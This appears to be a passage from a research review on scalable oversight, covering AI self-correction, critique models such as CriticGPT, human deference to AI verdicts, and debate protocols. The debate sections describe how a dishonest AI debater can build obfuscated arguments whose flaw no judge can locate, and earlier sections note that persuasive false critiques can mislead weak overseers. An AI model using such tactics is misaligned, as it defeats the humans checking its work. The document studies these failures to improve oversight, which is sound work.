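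A model could get a perfect score on this measure by always going back to the start. That doesn't explain the larger models' results, because their choices clustered around the reference location. But the reference location came from three other AI models, and the researchers used the earliest suggestion whenever the three disagreed. They describe the percentages as a way to compare the two styles of writing, not as absolute measures of accuracy.

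The 60–80% figure and the two- to fourfold advantage of restarting from error-free text give a rough estimate of what perfect localization would add. If 80% of restarts already began from error-free text and those succeeded twice as often as the rest, perfect localization would produce about 11% more repairs. If only 60% did and they succeeded four times as often, it would produce about 43% more. These estimates assume that the errors models locate incorrectly are as easy to fix as the others, which is probably too optimistic.

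With the oracle, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Not all of the gain came from finding errors. Writing one thought at a time could improve the answers before any correction. The oracle also stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, so a model could benefit just from having several tries. The researchers say it is unclear whether the method is genuine self-correction or structured resampling.

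### When the model must also decide whether to revise

Without the oracle, the model has to judge its own answers, and the gains disappear. The researchers tried four rules for when to revise. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of initial answers that would have to be wrong for revision to break even.

| The model revises if | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even share of wrong answers |
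|---|---|---|---|
| A single check finds an error | 10.9% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Any of nine checks finds one | 21.4% | 8.1% | 73% |
| Most of nine checks find one | 12.7% | 6.3% | 67% |
| All nine checks find one | 6.0% | 3.5% | 63% |

Under every rule, revision would help only if the model were wrong in well over half of cases. Requiring more agreement among the checks reduced the damage, but it reduced the repairs almost as much.

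The checks also became less reliable from round to round. The model was increasingly likely to re-flag right answers that stayed in the loop, and each new revision could make them wrong. Among answers that the model was still rejecting when the rounds ran out, revision had broken 77.4% of those that were right at the start and fixed 5.4% of those that were wrong. Among answers that the model eventually accepted, revision had broken 2.5% of the initially right ones and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones.

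The final version of the system therefore keeps a revision only if the model accepts it, and otherwise returns to the original answer. With this rule, the loop fixed more answers than it broke in nearly every round. It also did better than two established self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, on every model except the smallest. The researchers added the rule after seeing which outcomes were harmful, so it may help less elsewhere.

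They conclude that verification is the remaining bottleneck. Their main experiments support this only partly, because they replaced the model's verdicts with the truth but did not test the model's own verdicts with true locations. The rough estimate above is also consistent with this conclusion. Even 43% more repairs would raise the share of wrong answers fixed after a single check from 6.2% to only about 9%, while 10.9% of right answers would be broken.

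How readily a model rejects a wrong claim also depends on where the claim seems to come from. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen and colleagues planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. They repeated the test with an identical copy of the statement in a user message, a tool's output or a note from the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these sources made the model significantly more likely to say the statement was wrong. On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected the statement 16.7% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning and 70.0% of the time when the copy appeared as a memory note.

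The copy might have helped just by pointing to the error. To rule this out, the researchers put the second copy inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose only to 23.3%. Each test used 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the statement when not asked to audit anything, so the rates would be different in ordinary work.

Rejecting the false statement did not lead to better final answers. Qwen reached the right answer in 76.7% of these problems without the memory note and 80.0% with it. Without the note, it usually recalculated the result without mentioning the planted error. The note raised the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B openly rejected the statement from 0% to 86.7%, but its right final answers fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that announces a replacement value sometimes commits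 to a wrong one, whereas a model that silently recalculates can still revise its answer.

An overseer who reads the trace would still benefit from the open rejection because it shows where the AI went wrong. Some newer models may not need the prompting. In a small test, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rejected the planted statement every time, wherever it appeared. But reasoning training did not always remove the effect. Qwen3-30B still gained 30 percentage points from the memory note with reasoning turned on.

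### Marking the error and asking for a correction

Editing in place keeps the flawed solution visible, as in the hint experiment described earlier from *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. In that experiment, GPT-4o-mini had up to three tries to correct each of its wrong answers to math problems.

| Hint | Fixed on the first try | Fixed within three tries |
|---|---|---|
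| None, only the news that the answer was wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Paragraphs that the detector suspected | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Exact words that the detector suspected | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| True location | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Telling the model an error's true location, here meaning the passages that two stronger AI models marked, raised its success on the first try by about 70%. Most of that advantage was gone after three tries, so knowing the location mainly let the model make the same repairs sooner.

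Starting over worked better than correcting the original solution. The researchers generated ten new solutions to each problem that GPT-4o-mini had got wrong. At least one of the ten was right for 56.4% of the problems. The most common answer was right for 25.8%, and the detector's choice was right for up to 35.2%. The comparison is uneven because ten new solutions take more computation than three corrections. But the correction loop used the known answer to decide when to stop, and neither way of choosing among new solutions used it.

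GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku repaired fewer mistakes when they followed their own location hints. Li suggests that this may be not only because the hints were wrong, but also because a model that sees its old solution tends to follow it.

Repeated rounds of checking and solving again helped the two older models much more. Within three rounds, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its mistakes and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 60.8%. Li's third model, DeepSeek, made far fewer mistakes but fixed only 20.0% of them. Li proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Most of GPT-3.5's mistakes were miscalculations, which rechecking can catch, whereas DeepSeek more often set the problem up wrongly or reasoned badly.

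The evidence for this hypothesis is thin. The models classified their own errors, and the classification apparently covered only some of DeepSeek's 30, because Li reports that 44% were errors of setup and no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. If the hypothesis is right, it is bad for weak overseers, because the mistakes that remain in a very capable AI's work would be the ones where knowing the location helps least.

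### Knowing the place but not the remedy

An AI that has misunderstood something needs to know what it misunderstood. In the *MMErroR* test described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose more when it was told the type of error than when it was told the location. The table shows how much each hint raised the accuracy of all five models they tested, compared with seeing the faulty reasoning alone.

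| Model | Told which step was wrong | Told what type of error it was |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.5 points | +8.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.5 | +2.5 |

The error types were misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, applying the wrong knowledge and reasoning badly. The three strongest models gained much more from being told the type of error than from being told which step was wrong, while the two weaker ones gained only slightly more. A model probably has to be fairly capable to find the right reading when told only that it misunderstood the question.

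The experiment supplied the correct error type, which a real overseer would have to work out. Even when told that the reasoning contained exactly one error, the best model named the right type in only 66.65% of cases, compared with between 76% and 90% for human experts. A wrong diagnosis could lead the AI to change something that was correct, and the experiment did not test how much harm that would do.

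*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between knowing where an error is and having it repaired. The study asked three models questions about tables with missing values, impossible entries, inconsistent formats and similar defects. In 154 cases, human reviewers had found every defect that affected the answer and decided what to do about each. The models answered from the original table, a copy with those defects marked, and a copy the reviewers had repaired. The results below are for models that could write and run code.

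| Model | Original table | Defects marked | Defects repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the defects added between 8 and 11 percentage points, but the researchers could not rule out a true gain of zero for any of the three models. Repairing the marked defects added another 39 to 59 points, so repair was the bottleneck here by a wide margin.

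The model must still decide how to handle a marked error. Suppose a row in the shop's sales table is missing the price of a pen. If the row lists 96 pens and a total of 144, the model can work out that the price was 1.50 and fill it in. If the total is missing too, the model has to leave the row out of the calculation. The reviewed tables averaged between seven and eight affected rows, and a single wrong decision could make the final answer wrong. If its mistakes were independent, a model that handled each row correctly 95% of the time would handle all eight affected rows in a table correctly only 66% of the time.

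The study also shows that better instructions can help even when the model has already found every affected row. In a separate test, Qwen Plus first searched for the defects itself, and in 111 cases its list included every affected row. It then answered 57 of the 111 questions correctly when given general instructions on what it was allowed to change. With detailed instructions on recovering values, reading inconsistent formats and checking the result, it answered 72 correctly from the same lists but still got 39 wrong.

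The repaired tables gave the models much more help than a skilled repairer's advice would have, since the reviewers had already done all the repairs and removed any doubt about the data. Faulty data can also be harder to repair than faulty reasoning, because a table may not contain the information needed to replace a missing value, whereas a model can usually recalculate a discount from the lines above it. Even with the repaired tables, the three models answered only 29% to 68% of the questions correctly without code, because they still had to do the calculations.

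## Critique models that point out errors to a human

A weak overseer who could not have found an error alone may still recognize it once a critique model points it out. A critique makes the overseer's job easier only if judging an objection takes less skill or effort than finding one.

### When confirming is easier than searching

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) includes a logic puzzle in which checking an error that has been pointed out is much easier than finding it. The solver has to set nine variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions all hold. One condition holds if *g* is false, *f* is true, or *a* is true. If a critique names this condition, the overseer only has to look up three values. If *g* is true and *f* and *a* are both false, the solution is wrong, and the overseer doesn't need to read the other conditions.

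*Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human judgments about AI critiques, saved annotators work in a similar way. An AI judge flagged passages in records of agents' work, and human annotators assessed whether each flag's location and critique were correct. They did not look for errors in runs the judge had left unflagged, because that would have meant doing the original evaluation themselves. The dataset therefore measures how often the judge's objections were right, but not how many errors it missed.

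Some objections are hard to confirm. If a critic says that a report leaves out an important side effect, the overseer may have to read the whole report to confirm the omission. Judging an objection can also be as hard as answering the original question. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Checking the plan may raise complex economic questions whose answers depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

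### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested model-written critiques of summaries that focused on one aspect of a longer text. Human evaluators listed as many flaws in each summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Across all the summaries, evaluators with critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time.

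But people who see a list of objections may accept false ones. To check for this, the researchers had some summary writers include a subtle flaw. The same writers later judged whether the evaluators had found it and whether their other objections were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Evaluators alone | Evaluators with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
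| Average number of valid objections | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of valid objections hardly changed, so the evaluators were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. The first row measures detection and localization together, because all of these summaries were flawed and the evaluator had to name the actual flaw. Evaluators with help still missed more than half of the intended flaws.

Summaries are also an easy test for oversight because the evaluators could have done the task themselves, usually within ten minutes. The critiques made them more thorough, but the experiment does not show whether critiques would help people judge work they could not have done.

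Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect flaws that it doesn't mention in its critiques. They had a model write two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own score for how likely each answer was to contain a flaw. In the second, a human read a critique of each answer and judged whether the objection was valid and how serious it was. If the first method works better, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey, which would be detection without localization inside a single model.

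The score did better on summaries and logic puzzles, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap between the two stayed about the same as models became more capable. The researchers suggest that a model might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries are often flawed, which would help it predict quality without knowing what is wrong. So a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model has found a flaw and failed to describe it. The critiques had an advantage of their own, because the model could suggest objections it had little confidence in and leave the human to discard the bad ones.

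### CriticGPT and bugs in code

OpenAI later tried critiques on a harder task, reviewing code that ChatGPT had written for real requests. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained for this task. CriticGPT attaches each of its comments to a quoted passage, so every comment includes a location.

In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted this line and pointed out that a folder whose name starts the same way would also pass. A reviewer can confirm this by trying "/safedir2". The same critique exaggerated how serious other issues in the code were.

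The training had four main steps.

1. Contractors insert a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and write an explanation of it. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractors compare several critiques of the altered code. They record whether each one mentions the inserted bug, whether it invents problems and how good it is overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings.
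4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The inserted bugs gave contractors a known error to judge each critique against. Without a known error, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed. The inserted bugs were harder to find and usually more serious, but they differed from the mistakes a model makes by itself. The natural bugs were more realistic but easier to find, since a person had already caught them. Neither set included natural bugs that people overlook, and a weak overseer most needs help with those.

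In another experiment, closer to this case, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to another person, who found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to.

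CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On the natural bugs, contractors preferred its critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons. The researchers think human reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Some also lacked knowledge of the subject or the software libraries involved.

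More comments raise the chance of including the real bug, but also the chance of inventing one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 possible critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per quoted passage, the first critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the second scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers could not say which balance would be best for training an AI on the resulting judgments.

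Human reviewers could improve this trade-off by starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those humans wrote alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The AI therefore did most of the localization, and the humans mainly removed false alarms. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to human ones in 60.4% of comparisons, and by this measure the teams did no better than CriticGPT alone.

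To test whether a bare verdict could reveal more than a critique, the researchers trained separate models to judge only whether someone had tampered with the code. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the inserted bugs. Looking for a specific fault in code therefore sometimes revealed errors that a model trained only to detect tampering had missed.

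Critiques did not help in every setting. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect this is because they sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

The study also used mostly short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues warn that real bugs can be spread over many lines and "may not be simple to localize or explain", but they did not test such bugs. To judge a critique of one, an overseer might have to understand how several distant parts of the program interact, which would remove much of the advantage of having a critic.

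### What newer critics catch and what they invent

By 2026, AI critics could find many errors in long expert documents. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Combining critics can therefore catch many more errors, but the study did not measure how many false objections an overseer would have to sort through.

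A critic's precision, the share of its objections that are right, determines how much work a human must do to separate the right objections from the wrong ones. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 found 64% of the inconsistencies inserted into long technical documents. The researchers also checked 196 objections it had raised about 50 research papers and judged 136 of them to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed, a precision of 69%.

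Precision was far lower on SPOT, a benchmark by Son and colleagues (2025) with 91 errors in published papers, all of which the papers' authors confirmed. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), no model Son and colleagues tested found more than 21.1% of these errors or had a precision above 6.1%. The models were older than today's best. Measured precision can also be too low if every objection outside the list of known errors counts as false, because GPT-5's results show that published papers contain many unrecorded errors.

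Studies in which experts judge each objection avoid this problem. The same survey describes work by Kim and colleagues (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* journals. On a combined measure of how correct, important and well supported the criticisms were, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review 48.2%, though GPT-5.2's individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also overlapped with one another much more than human reviews did, so a second AI reviewer may add less than a second human.

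A critic can also produce an objection because the prompt asks for one. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had five models review claims that contained known flaws. A researcher read 100 of the reviews and found that all raised some concern, but only 44 identified the actual flaw. An overseer who rejected every claim that drew a concern would have been right all 100 times, but often would not have learned what was wrong. The sample was balanced across models, subjects and ways of presenting the claim, so 44% is not an estimate of how often critics succeed in ordinary use.

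Critiques can greatly change human judgments even when it is unclear whether they improve them. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers of AI-made advertisements marked the scenes where the product looked wrong. When reviewers could see an AI's findings, their majority vote marked 58% of scenes. In other reviews of the same advertisements, with the findings hidden, reviewers marked 26% on average. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the findings and 2.9 without. The AI may have helped reviewers notice more real errors, since one reviewer's attention had faded without it, but some of the extra marks could reflect deference to the AI. The experiment involved only a handful of reviewers, and the two percentages compare a majority vote with an average.

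### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In an experiment, a judge can reject flawed work because of a false objection and still be scored as correct. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight studies usually score the verdict and pay far less attention to whether the judge found the true flaw. A judge who relies on superficial signs of error might do well in the study and then fail on harder problems.

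Recchia and colleagues therefore assembled datasets in which experts had confirmed both that a solution was flawed and what was wrong with it. They asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 to judge each solution and describe any error. The table shows the best score on each task, so its two columns may come from different models.

| Dataset | What the model checks | Verdict score (F1) | True flaw identified |
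|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | AI answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science solutions, with flaws written by experts | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | AI solutions to problems that use theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Individual sentences in AI answers about surgery | 0.94 | 82% |
| CELS Lojban | The same for Lojban, a constructed language | 0.90 | 87% |
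| Meta Python650 | Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Alt Meta Python650 | Arguments that judge the program correctly but misidentify its errors | Not scored | 40% |

F1 here measures how well the model recognizes sound work, while the last column covers only flawed work, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of poor localization. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini gave about equally good verdicts on the science solutions, but GPT-4o was worse at identifying the actual error, which a study that scored only verdicts would have missed.

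The task in the last row is close to that of an overseer reading a flawed critique. Each argument reaches the right conclusion about a program, but its explanation of the program's errors is wrong. The best model identified the problem with the argument in only 40% of cases, and human experts in 26%. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the low scores may reflect unclear cases. But Yeadon and colleagues similarly found that monitors easily miss a faulty step when the final answer is right.

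Disagreement about the true flaw affects the other scores too. The researchers showed o3 the correct and flawed science solutions together and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in only 78.5% of cases. A Claude model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error and may have favored certain styles of explanation.

### What a critique has to contain

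Identifying the right flaw may not be enough for whoever has to fix it. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, with a human rather than a model as the critic. A model writes a detailed description of a video, a trained human critiques it, and the model revises it. The human then edits the critique until the model's revision is fully accurate.

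Cen and colleagues trained models on the original descriptions, critiques and revisions. They ran ablations, experiments that vary one part of a method to see how much it matters, and found that the results depended on three properties of the critiques. The bill for pens can illustrate these properties.

| Property | A critique of the bill that lacks it |
|---|---|
| Precision: the objections are true | It blames the subtraction in step 4 |
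| Recall: no error is left out | It mentions step 3 but overlooks a second error in step 1 |
| Constructiveness: it explains what to change | It calls step 3 wrong but doesn't mention that the discount should be 10% |

The third property goes beyond localization, because a critique can name the right step and still give little help in fixing the error. In the earlier experiments, for example, models gained more from being told the type of error than its location. However, the ablations measured how well models learned from critiques, and a human overseer who only has to accept or reject the work may not need a suggested correction. The critics were also trained experts who could watch the video and check every detail, so they were not weak overseers.

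### When a false critique is convincing

The most serious problem with critique models is that a weak overseer may be unable to tell a true objection from a persuasive false one. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work. Training could make this worse if it rewards critics for objections that humans find convincing.

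The harm from false critiques depends on the critic's precision and on how well the overseer filters its objections. Suppose a quarter of the objections are true and the overseer accepts 90% of those. If the overseer also accepts 10% of the false ones, 75% of the accepted objections are true. If the overseer accepts half of the false ones, only 37.5% of the accepted objections are true, and most would point the overseer to the wrong place.

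Even experts can miss many of an AI's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some outputs of an AI that judges teaching videos, then had education experts check the outputs. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Because they seldom changed their own ratings in response to the AI, they did not always adopt the errors they missed.

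People with less expertise may defer more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban. Participants could question an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. They answered 55% correctly before the conversation and 71% afterward, but would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer. When that answer was wrong, their confidence in it still rose on average, though less than when it was right.

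Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had exposed the mistake by drawing out contradictions, combining information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the AI had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In a second study, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Both studies used models from 2023.

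The kind of information a critic shows can make a difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some participants saw only the fact-checker's search results and quotations from websites, some also saw its reasoning and verdict, and some had no help.

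| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |

The quotations improved judgments when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Similarly, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's two most likely answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong.

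The advantage of showing only evidence disappeared as participants gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1% in the first round. The search results and quotations no longer improved their judgments of the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone.

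## Debate: letting an opponent find the error

When a critique model objects to an AI's work, the overseer has to decide alone whether the objection is right. In debate, the AI that did the work can answer the objection, and its opponent can attack the answer, until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle. The opponent localizes the error by choosing where to attack.

### Two computers and a referee

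Debate works best when the work being checked is a computation. Suppose a client pays two companies to run the same program, which takes 1,048,576 steps, and they report different results. The client doesn't have the resources to run the program, but it can referee and find a disputed step by binary search.

1. The companies agree on the program's starting state and disagree on its final state.
2. The referee asks both for the state halfway through, after step 524,288.
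3. If the two answers match, the referee continues with the second half of the program. If they differ, the referee continues with the first half.
4. The referee asks for the state in the middle of that half, and keeps halving in the same way.
5. After 20 rounds, one step is left. The companies agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. The referee carries out this step and sees which company is wrong.

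Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and a program twice as long needs only one more round. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a protocol of this kind that gives the client the correct answer if at least one of the companies is honest. A program's full state can be very large, so the protocol uses hashes, short fingerprints that two different states will practically never share. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on real cloud servers.

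The search finds a step where one company went wrong, but not necessarily its first error. If a company makes a mistake at step 100 and undoes it at step 200, both companies will report the same state at the halfway point, and the referee will look only at the second half. This is harmless because the early mistake did not cause the wrong result.

One of the method's two conditions is that the process is deterministic, so that two honest companies always report the same states. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that the search breaks down when the steps involve chance. If each step included a coin toss, a dishonest company could report 20 heads in a row. Each toss would look plausible, although the chance of the whole run is less than one in a million. Fixing the random numbers in advance would solve this in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt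 that real AI systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when the process is chaotic.

The honest company also has to know the true state at every point the referee asks about, which it learns by running the program. A company that knew only that its rival's final result was wrong could not say which half contained the error.

*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the idea to a client who wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate. The models might, for example, predict how proteins interact, where checking a single prediction takes an expensive laboratory experiment. In the simplest version, two competing parties each report what they claim are the true values for a sample of cases. If the reports differ, the client tests one disputed value and accepts the rest of the report from the party that was right about it. One test is enough only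 because the client assumes that one party never reports a false value. If both parties could make honest mistakes, the client would learn little about the other values from finding one error.

### From computations to arguments

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that humans can't judge directly. Two AIs argue against each other, and a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

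Suppose an AI says that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. Its opponent asks how many are below 500,000. If the AI gives the true figure, 41,538, it commits itself to 36,962 primes in the upper half, which is two too many. The opponent then splits the upper half in the same way and keeps choosing a half with a wrong count. After about 20 rounds, the AI has to give a false answer about whether a single number is prime, and the judge needs to test only that number.

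A dispute over a written argument can narrow in a similar way. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One AI says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They continue until they disagree about a single inference that the judge can check. The AI that attacked the proof can't move on to another lemma, because it has committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people can reliably check an inference full of terms they don't understand.

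"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems far too long for the judge to work through. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know which step to attack.

Later work tried to avoid that assumption. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a protocol in which one AI writes out every step of its work, the other points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. For example, if an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn includes a badly designed study, its opponent names the study, and the judge reads only that one. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the work is, and the honest AI needs only slightly more computation than the task itself requires.

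However, the AI has to write every step in a form a human can check. It may have learned shortcuts that let it answer quickly even when the human-readable version is far too long to write out. Suppose its own reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each would take 1,000 steps to explain to a human. Writing everything out would take a million steps. If the AI writes its own 1,000 steps and then explains only the one its opponent disputes, it writes 2,000. But the opponent may not know which of the 1,000 large steps is wrong, and then it can't choose the right one to dispute.

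### When neither debater can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem had come up when people debated physics problems before judges who knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. In each round, the debaters made claims and objections, and the debate then continued with one disputed claim.

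Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent cross-examine the debater about its meaning. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion so that both debaters knew the argument was wrong but neither could find the flaw.

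They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them, but there is no known fast way to find the factors of a number like this. Suppose a dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors other than itself, and gives two reasons:

1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number *X*.
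2. It has no prime factor larger than *X*.

The dishonest debater chooses *X* so that both claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of them is false, but can't tell which. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater can split the chosen range in two and make the same kind of argument again. An honest debater who could reliably choose the right range each time could factor the number.

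The general recipe does not require cryptography. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

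In formal logic, a debater can construct an argument whose error is hard to locate. Let *F* be the false conclusion and *A* any statement with an even chance of being true. The debater claims "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false, but finding out which means finding out whether *A* is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split these two claims into four, using two further uncertain statements, so that still only one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, counting the original pair as the first, there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

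If nobody knows where the flaw is, the judge can only check steps at random. With one flaw in 1,000 steps, checking ten steps gives a 1% chance of finding it, and a 50% chance would take 500 checks. But if the argument could fail only when at least 50 steps were wrong, ten checks would find one of them about 40% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't find the flaws, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or robust enough to survive several errors.

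An honest debater who can't locate the flaw in a long argument can still tell the judge that there must be one. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a debater who can't say what is wrong with it, and a few checked steps that are all correct. The judge can either accept the complaint and reject every long argument, including the sound ones, or ignore it and accept obfuscated ones.

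The honest debater might try to show that a flaw would have been easy to find if there were one. Barnes and Christiano think this could work for RSA-2048, because a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of a primality test. It is less likely to work in physics, where an expert may distrust an argument because of an intuition built by solving many problems. In one comparison with honest arguments, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge without training in physics probably could not tell these apart.

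The researchers did not report how often obfuscated arguments succeeded and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Their study therefore shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Still, it is a clearer case of localization as the bottleneck than most results about AI checkers, because the honest debater is as capable as its opponent and already knows there is an error, but can't help the judge without locating it.

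### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) change the rules of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The researchers first presented the protocol in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026.

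1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true. The prover receives a small opening reward that depends on how far the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims that together should settle it.
4. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
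5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judges a claim small enough to check directly. The prover gains or loses according to the gap between this judgment and the estimator's probability.

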